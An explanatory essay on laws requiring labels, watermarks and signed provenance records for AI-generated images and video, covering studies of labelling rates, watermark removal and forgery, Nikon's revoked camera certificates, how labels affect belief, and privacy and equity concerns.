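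Both tests came before California's duty on platforms, so they can't show whether the law will work. They do show how little voluntary promises had achieved, and they provide a baseline. If someone repeats Indicator's test in 2027 and the rate is still near 30%, the law will have changed very little.

Many files also had no label for a platform to find. In a 2025 study of 50 widely used image generators, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig found that only 38% added adequate machine-readable marks to their output. The European duty to add such marks did not yet apply.

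At these rates, a missing label is only weak evidence that a video is not generated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 videos on a platform are generated and the platform labels 30 of them. Of the 970 unlabeled videos, 70 are generated, so a missing label lowers the probability that a video is generated only from 10% to about 7%.

### Watermarks under attack

California requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Peer-reviewed tests suggest that watermarks often fall short of this standard. In 2025 Kassis and Hengartner reported an attack on several leading watermarks that left the images still looking good. Even with the most durable watermark, detectors recognised at most 43% of the images after the attack.

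Müller and colleagues showed the same year that an attacker could also add some types of generator watermark to genuine photographs without the company's secret key. A politician could use such a method to make a real, embarrassing photograph test as AI-generated, and so claim the liar's dividend with apparent scientific support.

Both teams tested published designs, and a company's private watermark may resist attacks better or worse. Most people who share a generated picture don't try to attack its watermark. So a watermark is reasonably useful for labelling ordinary posts on a platform, but a court or an investigator shouldn't treat its presence or absence as conclusive.

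### Nikon's revoked certificates

Signatures failed in a different way in September 2025. Nikon had just added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera through a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators. A photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw and eventually got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued.

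PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the pug picture kept passing verification because the available tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced a tool to check, it rejected the picture.

The cryptography worked, but the camera had put a valid signature on something it never photographed, much as a motor vehicle department might issue a valid mobile license to an impostor. The mistake also hurt honest photographers, because Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof. Under C2PA, an issuer can limit a revocation to signatures made after a certain time, which protects earlier pictures if a thief steals a key. That would have helped little here, because the flaw seems to have been present since the service began.

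Requiring cameras to sign what they record will not by itself prevent this kind of failure. California's camera rule doesn't require independent security tests. But its platform rule requires an interface that "reliably indicates" where content came from, and a prosecutor could argue that a platform that ignores revoked certificates violates that requirement.

### What labels do to belief

Even an accurate label may not have the effect lawmakers want. In a 2025 study, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed claims illustrated with real or AI-generated images to more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. Labels on the generated images made people less likely to believe false claims, as intended, but also less likely to believe true ones. When labels were in use, people also found false claims more credible if they came with human-made images, which had no label.

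That last result is the most worrying because the participants seem to have treated a missing label as a sign that the claim was true, although a real photograph can illustrate a false claim. Viewers could make the same mistake about a fake whose label someone has removed. The problem may get worse as platforms label more content, since viewers will have more reason to rely on the labels.

Labels also fail to stop deepfakes from influencing people. In three experiments published in 2026, Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who were warned that the video was fake, and believed the warning, were still influenced by the confession when they judged the person. The experiments were small, with a few hundred participants or fewer in each. Their warnings were more specific than a typical platform label, so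 an ordinary "AI info" tag is unlikely to do better.

### Generators that don't comply

Critics object that anyone can download an open model and run it at home without a watermark. The laws only partly address this. The European guidelines apply Article 50 to complete open-source systems but not to a component such as a model on its own. From January 2027, California will forbid websites that distribute generators from knowingly offering ones that don't add the disclosure. That may keep unmarked models off popular sites, but it won't affect copies people already have. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must end the licence or give formal notice within 72 hours, but it has no duty to look for such changes.

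Supporters can reply that many people use whatever tool is most convenient. Most of the people who used Grok to edit pictures of women on X, for example, would probably not have set up an open model instead. A rule that covers only large commercial services can therefore get a very large number of pictures labeled. The reply is much weaker for fraud, because a criminal who hopes to steal millions from a company will take the trouble to find a generator that leaves no mark.

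The same division applies to files that have lost their records. From 2027, large platforms in California can't knowingly strip these records, and the rule covers messaging services that let users send something to more than 100 people at once. A company can also keep a copy of the signed record in a database and use the watermark to find it after someone takes a screenshot. These measures deal well with accidental loss but do less against a person who removes the record on purpose, and California's ban applies only to platforms. China forbids anyone to remove or forge labels maliciously, though officials still have to find out who did it.

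### Photographers at risk and people with old phones

A signed record could endanger a photographer. Suppose a woman films police beating a protester and sends the video to a newspaper. The record may show the time and her phone's model. If every picture from her phone carries the same certificate, the police could also match the video to pictures she has posted under her own name.

Designers can avoid much of this. C2PA's standard lets the photographer use a pseudonym or stay anonymous. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every picture, so nobody can link two pictures by their certificates. The camera data California requires include no name or location, and under its law, checking tools may not reveal personal information without the person's consent. But the record will be on by default, and a frightened witness may not think to turn it off. A newspaper can protect her by checking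 the original privately and publishing a copy without the sensitive details.

People without a certified device face the opposite risk, that nobody will believe them. California's rule covers only models first produced from 2028, and people will keep using older phones for years. They are likely to be poorer on average, and many live in countries without such a rule. If editors and insurers come to expect a signature, a tenant with an old phone will find it harder to prove that her ceiling leaked.

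None of the four laws requires anyone to treat an unsigned picture as false, but the labelling experiment suggests that people draw conclusions from missing labels anyway. Institutions that rely on signatures could reduce the harm by stating that they accept other evidence, such as a visit from an inspector or a message the tenant sent on the day. A credential would then save time, but people would not need one to be believed.

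### Where a record of origin helps

The *California AI Transparency Act* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) cites deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation as reasons for the law. A record of origin helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

Requiring content to carry its origin helps most with forged proof, provided that the honest party can certify what she captured. An insurer could ask for photographs taken in an app that signs them, which would work even if nobody could tell real pictures from generated ones. Labels on generated media help much less, because a forger will choose a tool that doesn't add them. They may catch careless forgers who use a popular generator and forget that it labels its output.

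A label does little for an uninvolved person, such as a woman shown in a sexual deepfake, because she can't use it to have the picture removed. The unique identifier in California's disclosure might help police trace the maker, but only if the company has kept a log that connects the identifier to an account, and the law doesn't require one. Requiring companies to keep such logs would help victims, but the logs would also record what every other user generates.

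If a picture shows no real person, viewers can learn this from a label. Under the European rules, someone who watches an invented actor or influencer should learn that she doesn't exist. A record of the content's origin might also help an inspector test a pornography producer's claim that he filmed nobody. A statement that AI was involved would not be enough, because he could have run real footage through a generator. California's requirement to state whether the system created or altered the content would help distinguish these cases, provided that the generator reports this correctly.

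The same watermark could keep police from searching for a child who doesn't exist. But since researchers have put generator watermarks on genuine photographs, an offender might be able to do the same with a picture of real abuse. Investigators could use a watermark to decide which pictures to examine first, but they would still need other evidence before they stopped looking for the child.
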